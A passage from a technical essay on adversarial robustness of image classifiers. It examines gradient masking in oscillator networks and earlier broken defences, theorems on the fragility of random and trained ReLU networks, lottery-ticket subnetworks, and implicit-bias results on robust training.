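A white-box attacker knows OPL's weights and can also train a ResNet-50, so they can use the transfer attack. OPL's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%. AutoAttack-rand gave a higher figure because it missed adversarial examples within the limit.

The true figure is probably lower still, because the two attacks may fool OPL on different images. The white-box attack turns about 10 of every 100 test answers from right to wrong, and the transfer attack about 16. Using both would therefore leave accuracy somewhere between about 60%, if the attacks had no overlap, and 71%. An attack designed for oscillators could lower it further.

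Adversarially trained networks, by contrast, lose far more accuracy to white-box attacks than to transfer attacks. Examples made on an ordinarily trained network lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 1.3 points, while a white-box attack lowered it by 37. For OPL, the transfer attack lowered accuracy by 16 points and the white-box attack by 10. Even for AKOrN without pre-training, full knowledge of the network barely helped the attacker, with accuracy at 64.98% under AutoAttack-rand and 67.05% under the transfer attack. Either oscillator networks have few weaknesses that a ResNet-50 doesn't share, or the white-box attacks are not finding them.

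The benefit of pre-training is also smaller under the transfer attack. OPL is 11.65 points ahead of AKOrN under AutoAttack-rand, but only 3.54 points ahead under the l∞ transfer attack. Much of the apparent gain may come from pre-training making the network harder to attack through its gradients.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the white-box accuracy. One of their two pieces of evidence that the gradients are informative is that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 81.81% accuracy, more than the white-box attacks did. If the gradients had been useless, Square Attack should have done better than PGD. This rules out the most severe form of gradient masking, in which gradients don't help an attacker at all.

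Square Attack's failure against OPL does not rule out partial masking. The attack tries random changes to an image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. When the network's output also varies at random, the attack can discard a useful change or keep a useless one. Its failure may therefore be due as much to the noise in OPL's output as to the absence of adversarial examples.

The other piece of evidence is that accuracy falls steadily as PGD takes more steps, from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100. Gradients pointing in arbitrary directions would be unlikely to improve the attack so steadily. But an attack can improve steadily and still miss many adversarial examples. In the l2 results, going from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points, so PGD seemed to have nearly converged, yet the transfer examples lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points.

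OPL does not refute claim C on CIFAR-10, because 70.59% is below the adversarially trained record. The result on CIFAR-100 is less clear, because Habibi and colleagues report these diagnostics only for CIFAR-10. Subtracting the same six points would leave OPL slightly above the CIFAR-100 record.

Claim B is easier to refute than claim C, because a network only has to reach the range that adversarial training reaches, not set a record. The network of Mądry and colleagues is in that range, with 44.04% under AutoAttack. A better attack would have to remove at least another 26 points from OPL's 70.59% to bring it down to that level. Attacks designed for a particular defence have often removed more than that.

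### Why robustness disappears in four dimensions

With four-dimensional oscillators, OPL becomes more accurate on clean images but loses all its robustness. In the same comparison, five other configurations with four-dimensional oscillators had robust accuracies between 0.02% and 4.01%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are tied together so tightly that an attacker can't move them separately, whereas an attacker can perturb a four-dimensional oscillator in ways that the other oscillators don't correct.

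It is also possible that the attack works better on four-dimensional oscillators. Miyato and colleagues report that two-dimensional oscillators fluctuate noisily from step to step. They also found that removing the projection from the update rule raised clean accuracy but left almost no robustness.

 

| AKOrN with two-dimensional oscillators | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With the projection | 84.6% | 64.9% |
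| Without the projection | 89.9% | 0.1% |

This is a surprising effect for such a small change. The update rule rescales the oscillators to length 1 with or without the projection, and Miyato and colleagues note that the projection affects only the size of each turn.

The size of the turn can matter a lot when the pull is strong. If the pull in the earlier example is ten times stronger, it becomes (6, 8) and still points at 53°. With the projection, the sum is (1, 8), and the oscillator turns to 83°, well past the direction of the pull. The next two steps take it to 4° and then 87°, so it swings back and forth without settling. Without the projection, the first sum is (7, 8), and the oscillator turns to 49°, close to the pull's direction.

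An oscillator that swings like this is hard to attack with gradients. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change to the image, and after several large swings the prediction may be accurate only over a tiny distance. I don't know whether the pulls in a trained AKOrN are strong enough to cause such swings, but the noisy fluctuations are what I would expect if they are. Large swings would explain why the two changes that remove the robustness, using four dimensions and omitting the projection, also raise clean accuracy.

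Testing both networks on adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 could help separate the two explanations. If the examples fool the four-dimensional network far more often than the two-dimensional one, the two-dimensional network is more robust to them. If they fool both about equally often, most of the difference under AutoAttack-rand comes from the attack.

The results also vary between training runs. The 76.63% is an average over five networks, with a standard deviation of only 0.76 points. But in a wider comparison of settings, Habibi and colleagues list two runs with identical settings and robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. The less robust network had the higher clean accuracy, 89.61% compared with 87.91%. Either the runs differed in some unlisted way or the same training can produce networks with very different robustness.

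### Two earlier claims that failed

Researchers have made similar claims for other unusual designs, and two of them show how a white-box test can go wrong.

k-winners-take-all changes the function that a network applies between layers. The usual function keeps every positive value, but this one keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose a layer keeps one of two values, 3.00 and 2.99. Raising the second by 0.02 makes it the winner, and the output jumps. Before the jump, the gradient contains no information about the second value, because that value is switched off. With thousands of units, the loss has such jumps very close to every image, and PGD follows slopes that end almost immediately.

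Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this defence and twelve others in 2020. They measured the loss at many random points around the image and followed the average trend, which smooths out the jumps. This attack found the adversarial examples that the jumps had hidden from PGD, and robust accuracy fell to almost zero.

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024), made a claim closer to OPL's. Its network takes in several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers by a vote that limits the influence of outliers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy close to that of the best adversarially trained networks, without adversarial training.

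Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues found that the randomness and the vote had masked the gradients, and that standard adaptive techniques removed most of the measured robustness. If a vote takes the median of several predictions, for example, the result depends only on the middle one. The gradient then shows only how to change that prediction, although the attacker has to change most of them to win the vote. Random noise adds to the problem because a different prediction may be in the middle each time.

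Every step of AKOrN's update rule is smooth, so it has no jumps like those in k-winners-take-all. But like *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, it combines random choices with a calculation whose gradient may poorly predict the effect of larger changes, which is a reason to take the transfer result seriously.

### What a convincing test would include

The tests of AKOrN and OPL described here all come from the teams that proposed them. Habibi and colleagues' figure of 64.98% for AKOrN agrees with the 64.9% of Miyato and colleagues, but both come from gradient attacks with EoT, so any weakness in that approach would affect both. Before a result like this counts against claim B or C, it should pass these checks:

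- The evaluation combines all the attacks, as AutoAttack does with its own four. The attacks should include transfer from several networks, among them other oscillator networks, which are likely to share more weaknesses with OPL than a ResNet-50 does.
- The white-box attack does at least as well as every transfer attack. One way to achieve this is to start PGD from the transferred example. Another is to compute gradients through a smoother version of the network, for instance one with smaller oscillator steps, and test the resulting images on the real one.
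- Randomness does not account for the result. The attacker should average over more draws until accuracy stops falling. OPL also has a version without random starts, which scored 76.81% in the same comparison of settings, and the standard four-attack AutoAttack would give a figure for it that is directly comparable with RobustBench.
- Accuracy falls to zero as ε grows.
- Independent researchers have the trained weights and have tried to break the network with an attack designed for it. Several training runs should give similar results under that attack.

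To count against claim B, a network must also have been produced without adversarial examples, which rules out an architecture search like NERO-Net's. Choosing settings by their robust accuracy is a borderline case, since it uses adversarial examples but passes only a few bits of information from them to the network. For claim C, each network in the comparison should be scored with the strongest attack known against it.

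## Theorems about networks with random weights

A robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, as the oscillator networks showed. Theorems avoid this problem, though they rely on assumptions. Several show that a network whose random weights are left as drawn is almost always fragile. Another shows that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that closely imitate other networks, including robust ones. These results are compatible, and together they explain why the choice of mask matters so much in the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

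An untrained network doesn't classify anything usefully, so "fragile" here means that a small change to the input reverses the network's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

### One gradient step in a two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with d inputs, k hidden units and one output:

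f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

The sum runs over the hidden units. Each wᵢ is a list of d weights drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1/d, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation function ψ can be, for example, the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The sign of f(x) is the network's answer. The input x has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

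The fragility follows from the sizes of the output and its gradient. Each product wᵢ · x has mean 0 and variance 1. The network applies the ReLU to each product, adds the k results with random signs and divides by √k, so the output's typical size doesn't depend on k. The ReLU sets about half the terms to zero, which gives the output variance 1/2 and makes |f(x)| typically about 0.7.

The gradient is

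∇f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ′(wᵢ · x) wᵢ

For the ReLU, ψ′ is 1 if a unit is active and 0 if it isn't. About half the units are active, and each wᵢ has length close to 1. Because the signs are random, the squared lengths roughly add up, so the gradient's length is also about √(1/2), or 0.7.

If f were exactly linear near x, a step of length t against the gradient would lower the output by t · ‖∇f(x)‖. A positive output would therefore reach zero at

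t = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≈ 0.7 / 0.7 = 1

and a slightly longer step would reverse the sign. The input has length √d, so the relative change is about 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, that is 1.8% of the input's length.

A step of this size is within the usual threat models. If an image's pixel values run from 0 to 1 and have a root mean square of 0.5, the step has an l2 length of 0.5, the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Under the same linear approximation, an l∞ attacker would need to change each value by about 3/255.

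The proof must also show that f is almost linear over such a distance. When ψ is smooth, Bubeck and colleagues show that a step of length 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the gradient's length stays roughly constant. The ReLU has a kink, so they instead bound how many units switch on or off. A step of length 1 in a fixed direction at right angles to the input rotates the input by 0.018 radians, which switches a given unit with probability 0.018/π, or 0.6%. But the attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to cover every direction at once, which requires conditions on the width.

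The required step is proportional to √log(1/γ), where γ is the allowed failure probability, so reducing γ from 1% to 0.01% makes the step about 1.4 times as long.

In experiments with one hidden layer, a gradient step reversed the sign for every input tested once d and k were both above 50. The search allowed quite long steps, but the average step length needed stayed about the same as d and k grew, as the theory predicts. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, though the deeper ones needed larger d and k before every sign flipped.

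Bubeck and colleagues note that, with the ReLU, a step in the direction Σ aᵢwᵢ would also work. This direction is the same for all inputs, so the attacker doesn't need the gradient at a particular input. By the estimates above, the step has to be about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step.

### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

The same distance appears in deeper networks. A ReLU network of any depth without bias terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, so the step that a linear approximation calls for is

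|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between the gradient and the input. Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, and |cos φ| is typically about 1/√d. The hard part is again to show that the gradient doesn't change much along the way.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. When the input changes slightly, few active units switch off, and those that remain keep the gradient above a minimum length. An attacker who keeps following the gradient therefore reverses the sign of the output. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, even one on which some other network would be robust, so the fragility comes from the weights, not the data.

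*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the condition that layers shrink. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Montanari and Wu only had to prove that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, whereas the earlier proofs covered a whole region around the input. Their result also holds in the infinite-width limit.

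| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed number | each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one | for the ReLU, from about d log² d to exp(d^0.24) | ReLU or smooth |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed number | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU |
| Montanari and Wu | fixed number | no upper limit, but must grow with d | continuous, with a derivative that doesn't grow too fast |

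Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth and any width have adversarial examples too. If the activation function is odd (ψ(−t) = −ψ(t)), the result holds even when only the first layer is convolutional. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reduces the distance from the input x to an adversarial example to about ‖x‖/√d and shows that one gradient step is enough to find one, if the width doesn't grow too much from layer to layer. This result is close to the best possible, because an attack on a random linear function needs at least that distance, up to a constant factor.

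All these theorems describe what happens as d becomes very large, and their constants can be enormous. For a network with one hidden layer, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the smallest width to be at least (C log d_max)^240, where d_max is the largest width, including the input, and C is an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1, a network with layers of equal width would need more than 10^780 units per layer. Experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, however, suggest that the effect begins at widths of about 50.

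The limit on depth, on the other hand, is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, if it is wide enough, gives almost the same output for every input of a given length. The reason is that each layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. If the angle was θ before a wide random layer, the angle θ′ after it satisfies

cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) · cos θ

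Two inputs 90° apart are about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. After enough layers they are practically identical. A network that deep has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives every input the same answer. For CIFAR-10, d³ is about 29 billion layers, while the leading network on RobustBench has 94 layers.

Montanari and Wu point out that a deep random network cannot avoid adversarial examples in this way if it gives each answer to a substantial fraction of the inputs, because in high dimensions most inputs then lie close to the boundary between the two answers. But a very deep network may be so irregular that a single gradient step no longer finds the boundary, much as PGD can fail on the oscillator networks.

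### Why a robust subnetwork can still exist

A fragility theorem shows that most random draws of the weights give a fragile network. A mask search starts from one draw and chooses a subnetwork based on the values of its weights, so the weights it keeps are no longer a random draw. There are so many possible masks that some subnetworks could be robust even if almost all are fragile.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed how much a mask can do. Take any ReLU network F with l layers, one output and weights within certain limits. Draw a second network with 2l layers and weights that are uniform between −1 and 1. If the second network is wide enough, then with high probability it has a mask for which

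|G(x) − F(x)| ≤ η for every input x of length at most 1

where G is the masked network. The required width is a polynomial in the size of F and in 1/η. The mask keeps about as many weights as F has, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds each weight of F out of random ones. Suppose F multiplies an input value by 0.3. In the random network, a signal passes through one weight W, a ReLU and a second weight u. If W = 0.61 and u = 0.5, a positive input comes out multiplied by 0.305. The ReLU blocks negative inputs on this path, so the mask keeps a second path with, say, W = −0.37 and u = −0.8, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.296. The mask removes the other paths from this input.

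A random path is within 0.01 of the target for positive inputs about once in 166 tries, and the same holds for negative inputs. With 1,000 hidden units to choose from, each search fails only about 0.2% of the time. The construction works without changing any weights because this many random values nearly always include the ones it needs.

Later theorems need much less over-parameterisation. A logarithmic amount is sufficient, according to the title of *Optimal Lottery Tickets via Subset Sum*, a paper listed in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024). The subset-sum approach is to add up several paths instead of looking for a single good one. Twenty random values have about a million subsets, so one of the sums will usually be very close to the target.

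Robustness carries over from F to the subnetwork if F is confident enough. Suppose F gives each class a score, and define its margin as the score of the correct class y minus the highest other score. Suppose also that each of G's scores is within η of F's on every image x′ that the attacker may use. For any wrong class j,

G_y(x′) − G_j(x′) ≥ (F_y(x′) − η) − (F_j(x′) + η) = F_y(x′) − F_j(x′) − 2η

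If F's margin is above 2η throughout the allowed region, the right-hand side is positive, so G gives the correct answer there too. For example, suppose F gives an attacked image a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog". With η = 0.2, G's scores are at worst 1.8 for "cat" and 1.7 for "dog", so its answer is still "cat". With η = 0.3, they could be 1.7 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", so the answer may change.

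The theorem of Malach and colleagues covers a single output, for which a margin above η is enough. For ten classes, a mask can divide a wider random network into ten unconnected parts, each approximating the score for one class.

This argument works only if the approximation holds at every point. A subnetwork that matched F only on average, or only on real photographs, could still differ from it at a few points, and an attacker would look for those points.

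The result is less practical than it sounds because it limits F's weights so that no layer can lengthen its input, a condition few trained networks satisfy. Dividing each layer's weights by a constant fixes this without changing a ReLU network's answers, but it shrinks the margin. If each of ten layers can lengthen its input by a factor of 3, the margin shrinks by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The error η must then shrink by the same factor, which requires a correspondingly wider random network.

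Masks that remove whole units are much weaker. Malach and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer network, choosing which hidden units to keep is only as powerful as leaving the first layer random and training the second. Training only the second layer can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit with arbitrary weights. This is consistent with the search by Fu and colleagues, in which whole-channel masks failed.

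### Why the theorem doesn't find the mask

Building the mask requires knowing the weights of F. If F was adversarially trained, the mask depends on the adversarial examples used to train F, so the subnetwork is no evidence against claim B, that some part of the system must be fitted to adversarial examples. If F became robust without adversarial examples, F is already a counterexample to claim B, even without the mask.

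The theorem also applies to fragile networks, so the same random network contains one subnetwork that imitates an ordinarily trained classifier and another that imitates an adversarially trained one. Both may classify clean images well, so accuracy on those images does little to help a search find the robust subnetwork. Fu and colleagues made their search favor robustness by attacking the subnetwork at every step.

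Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method can find the best mask for every data distribution. Such a method would also find nearly the best weights for any two-layer network, a problem believed to be intractable in general. Mask search may still work in practice, since training weights is just as hard in the worst case and usually works.

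The theorem shows that a network with enough random weights can contain a robust subnetwork. This removes one possible argument for claim A, that robustness requires weights fitted to adversarial examples. Experiments are needed to determine whether a search can find such a subnetwork in a network of ordinary size.

### Width, depth and initialisation

The initialisation made a difference in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analyse its effect together with that of width and depth. They use a measure called perturbation stability:

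P(f, ε) = average of ‖∇f(x) · (x − x̂)‖

Here x̂ is a random point within l2 distance ε of x, and the average is over inputs, random points and draws of the weights. Despite the name, a lower value means a more stable network. Their main theorem concerns lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. For a fully connected ReLU network with L layers, m units per hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs, it gives these upper bounds, up to a constant factor:

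| Initialisation | Variance of hidden-layer weights | Bound on P(f, ε)/ε |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/m | [ √(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ] · (1/√2)^(L−2) |
| He | 2/m | √(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
| Neural tangent kernel | 2/m | √(L³m/o) · exp(−m/L³) + 1 |

In all three cases, the bound first gets worse and then improves as width increases. Its first term is largest at a width of m = L³/2, which is 500 units for a ten-layer network. With He initialisation and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, that term is about 7.7 at a width of 500 and 0.003 at a width of 10,000. The bound then stays near its second term, 0.06, however wide the network becomes. Two earlier bounds grow without limit as networks get wider.

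Depth worsens the He and neural-tangent-kernel bounds polynomially but improves the LeCun bound exponentially. Going from two layers to ten divides the exponential factor in the LeCun bound by 16. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10, and the measured values followed the predicted trends. They also studied two-layer networks with very small initial weights, which change a lot during training. In these networks, extra width improved stability throughout, and the measured values were much lower than under lazy training.

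We can learn little about adversarial examples from the apparent advantage of LeCun initialisation. A LeCun network is a He network with every weight divided by √2. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this multiplies the output by a positive constant, so before training the two networks classify every input the same way and have the same adversarial examples. As Bartlett and colleagues note, the scale of the weights doesn't affect how far an input has to move before the output changes sign. The LeCun network's output changes less under a perturbation because the output is smaller. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal fades with depth, which also makes deep networks of this kind hard to train.

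Perturbation stability is also limited because it averages over random points. For a linear function of a CIFAR-10 image with a single output, the worst direction changes the output about 70 times as much as a random direction does on average. The measure could still rank networks correctly despite this difference alone, because it would be proportional to the average length of the gradient. But an attacker succeeds when the change exceeds the margin, and perturbation stability doesn't account for the margin. It also uses only the gradient at the original image, a limitation it shares with the Jacobian measure that Jung and colleagues tested.

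### How far the assumptions are from the experiments

Most of the theorems describe fully connected networks with no bias terms, normalisation or skip connections. The ResNets in the search experiments are convolutional and have both normalisation and skip connections. The fragility theorems also assume that the weights are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and they measure distance in l2, while most of the experiments use l∞.

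The distribution of the weights matters most for the pruning theorem. Malach and colleagues assume weights drawn uniformly from an interval, and their construction needs that variety to find a path close to each target value. The search of Fu and colleagues worked best with signed Kaiming constant initialization, which gives all the weights in a layer the same absolute value. A path through two such layers can multiply its input only by one number or its negative. Any other value requires adding several paths, which this theorem doesn't cover.

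The theorem also requires a random network with twice as many layers as the target and far more units. Fu and colleagues searched a random ResNet18 that was no larger than the adversarially trained network their subnetwork nearly matched. The theorem's construction would not have worked in a network of that size, so the search did better than the theorem guarantees.

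## Why ordinary training usually gives fragile networks

The fragility theorems for random weights don't cover trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on the data. For some kinds of data, mathematicians can prove that a robust network exists but ordinary training ends at a fragile one. This happens because many settings of the weights fit the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards some of them more than others, which is called implicit bias.

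Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) described this tendency for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks. Suppose that training uses the logistic loss and takes extremely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, and that at some point the network classifies every training example correctly. If training then continues, the direction of the weights θ approaches a stationary point of this problem:

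minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here f is the network's output and the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training therefore tends towards small weights that put every output on the correct side of zero by at least 1. A stationary point is a solution that no small adjustment improves to first order, so it may not be the solution with the smallest weights.

For a linear classifier, this bias helps against l2 attacks. The distance from an example to the decision boundary is the size of the output divided by the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints give the greatest distance. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved that adding one hidden layer can reverse the effect.

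### An example with clusters

This example is adapted from one of theirs. There are 100 inputs and 100 clusters of data, and the spread within each cluster is too small to matter. The centre of cluster 1 has the value 10 in the first input and 0 in all the others, the centre of cluster 2 has 10 in the second input, and so on. Clusters 1 to 50 are labelled +1 and the rest −1.

A network with one hidden unit per cluster can classify this data. Unit j computes ReLU(0.2xⱼ − 1), so it is active only near its own cluster. The network adds the outputs of units 1 to 50 and subtracts the outputs of the others.

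A network with two hidden units can do it too. One unit computes ReLU(0.1(x₁ + … + x₅₀)), the other does the same for x₅₁ to x₁₀₀, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. Each unit in effect responds to the average of 50 clusters.

| | One unit per cluster | Averaging units |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the cluster centres | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 204 | 3 |
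| Length of the smallest change that brings the output to zero and reverses it if exceeded | 7.07 | 1.00 |

Starting from the centre of cluster 1, an attacker can fool the averaging network by lowering each of the first 50 inputs by 0.1 and raising each of the others by 0.1, a change of length 1. The first unit falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, so the output is zero. The same change barely affects the network with one unit per cluster. Unit 1 falls from 1 to 0.98, and the units of the other clusters stay off because their inputs are far below the threshold. To bring this network's output to zero, an attacker has to lower input 1 from 10 to 5 and raise an input such as x₅₁ from 0 to 5, a change of length 7.07. That is half the distance between two cluster centres, so no classifier could do better on both clusters.

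The robust network's thresholds and separate units make its sum of squared weights 68 times as large. A training method that tends towards small weights is therefore less likely to produce this network.

### What the theorems cover

Vardi and colleagues proved a general version for training inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles. A wide enough two-layer ReLU network can withstand changes of length proportional to √d on every training example. But every stationary point of the small-weights problem is fragile. With m examples divided between two classes in fixed proportions, a change of length about √(d/m) reverses the network's answer. The same change, with its sign adjusted to the class, works on all the examples and on every network that training might reach, regardless of the network's width or starting weights.

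The main theorem covers at most about d/3 examples, where d is the input dimension, even if the inputs are exactly at right angles to each other. For inputs of CIFAR-10's size, that is 1,024 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger sets of random points, with up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000. A single small change still reversed the answers on all the examples closest to the margin, which made up at least 92% of each dataset. Networks with 100 hidden units were about as fragile as networks with 8,000.

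The theorem also covers only training examples, whereas robustness normally means robustness on new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes this limitation by assuming that the data come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles. The training set can then be very large. With high probability, gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new examples accurately but can be fooled by a change of length about √(d/k). A robust network for the same data withstands changes of length √d/8.

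Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, giving each input the label of its nearest training example is accurate and robust. The fragility therefore comes from the combination of network and training method rather than from the data.

However, the theorem's conditions are strict at realistic sizes. For d = 3,072 and cluster centres exactly at right angles, the assumption can hold for at most nine clusters if they are very tight (a standard deviation of 1/√d per input), and for none if the standard deviation is 1. The theorem explains how ordinary training can fail, but it does not establish that image classifiers fail for this reason.

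Whether robustness requires fitting the weights (claim A), or at least some part of the system (claim B), to adversarial examples depends on what has to change to avoid this failure. There are at least two ways to avoid it without adversarial examples.

### More detailed labels

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent step by step on similar clustered data, starting from very small weights. They proved that every hidden unit ends up close to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres, much like the two units in the example. The trained network has almost perfect clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy against changes of length about √(d/k).

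Li and colleagues then trained a network to predict the cluster instead of the class, and added up each class's cluster probabilities to get the class. Gradient descent now learned the clusters separately, and the resulting classifier was as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. The cluster labels alone don't guarantee this, since another network that Li and colleagues constructed predicts the clusters correctly but is still fragile. Implicit bias helps here by leading training to the robust network.

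They also tested the idea on images. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, then trained one ResNet18 on the two groups and another on the original ten classes. When both networks were used to classify images into the two groups, the one trained on ten classes was more robust to l2 PGD attacks. The same happened with MNIST digits grouped into even and odd.

But ordinary CIFAR-10 training already uses ten-class labels, and the ordinarily trained network of Ilyas and colleagues had 0.0% robust accuracy at an l2 limit of 0.5. Going from two labels to ten therefore helps, but gives much less robustness than adversarial training. The theory suggests labelling finer features within each class. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which labels for object parts made recognition substantially more robust.

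### A different activation function

The other way keeps the class labels and changes the network. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, pReLU. A hidden unit with weights w computes

ReLU(w · x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between x and w, so a larger p weakens a unit's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

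The data consist of K clusters in D dimensions, divided into two classes. The cluster centres have length 1 and are exactly at right angles to each other, and each coordinate of an input has variance α²/D around its cluster's centre. The training labels give each input's class but not its cluster.

A short calculation explains why p matters. When training starts from very small weights, each unit first changes direction, roughly so as to increase its total response to the clusters of its class. Suppose the class has 50 clusters and the unit's weights have length 1. If the unit points at one centre, its total response is 1 whatever the value of p. If it points at the average of all 50, the cosine with each centre is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, and the total response is

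50 × 0.14 ≈ 7.1 for p = 1, and 50 × 0.14³ ≈ 0.14 for p = 3.

Averaging therefore gives seven times the response with the ReLU and one-seventh with p = 3. For a class of n clusters, the ratio is n^(1 − p/2), which drops from above 1 to below 1 as p passes 2.

Min and Vidal proved that the averaging classifier fails under attacks slightly longer than 1/√K, while a classifier with a pReLU unit for each cluster withstands any attack shorter than about √2/2 ≈ 0.71. With 100 clusters (K = 100), the averaging classifier's limit is 0.1, about a seventh of the other's, as in the earlier example. In 2024 they conjectured, but had not proved, that training would reach these classifiers. Their evidence was a partial analysis of early training and an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. In the experiment, ReLU units learned the two class averages, and pReLU units with p = 3 learned all ten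 cluster centres.

Li and colleagues' theorem largely settled the ReLU half of the conjecture. Min and Vidal (2025) then proved the other half for every p > 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. Their theorem assumes a squared-error loss, equally many examples from each cluster, little spread within the clusters and small starting weights. They also proved that no classifier can withstand attacks of length √2/2 on this data, so ordinary training makes a pReLU network almost as robust as possible.

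In the test with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the choice of activation mattered more than depth. ReLU networks with two and four layers, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all failed to become robust, while a pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the theoretical limit.

On this data, claims A and B are false. No adversarial example influences the weights, the labels or the training inputs, and the proof covers every l2 attack, so gradient masking can't explain the result. Adversarial training could add almost nothing, so it isn't needed for the highest robustness either, contrary to claim C. The result doesn't automatically carry over to photographs, because nobody has shown that their classes consist of tight clusters at right angles.

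Min and Vidal's 2024 experiments on real images are encouraging but limited. They trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden units to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits. As p increased, robust accuracy under an l∞ gradient attack rose, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Robustness also increased with p when they fed Caltech256 features from a pretrained ResNet152 into a pReLU network, and when they trained networks on the usual ten-digit MNIST task. But the MNIST parity networks did not learn the individual digits, so the mechanism in the theorem can't fully explain the improvement there.

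Gradient masking is also a concern on real images, where the theorem doesn't rule it out. For p = 3, the slope of a unit's response is zero when the unit is just switching on. At the centre of one cluster, the gradient therefore contains no information about the units for other clusters, even though a longer step in their direction would activate them. A transfer attack from a ReLU network would help check for this. The comparison is with ReLU networks, so it doesn't show how close pReLU comes to adversarial training.

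Ordinary training may also be too slow to reach a robust network. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a ReLU network with two hidden units in a simple setting where ordinary training approaches the most robust solution. The gap to the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap that remains after 1,000 steps takes a million steps in total, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10³⁰. An implicit bias towards robustness has little practical use if it works this slowly.

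### The law of robustness

A network also has to be large enough to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting it, where d is the number of input dimensions. Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters, so a smooth fit takes about nd.

"Smooth" here means having a small Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit change of the input. In terms of the number of parameters p, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives the bound, up to constants, as

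L ≥ √(nd / p)

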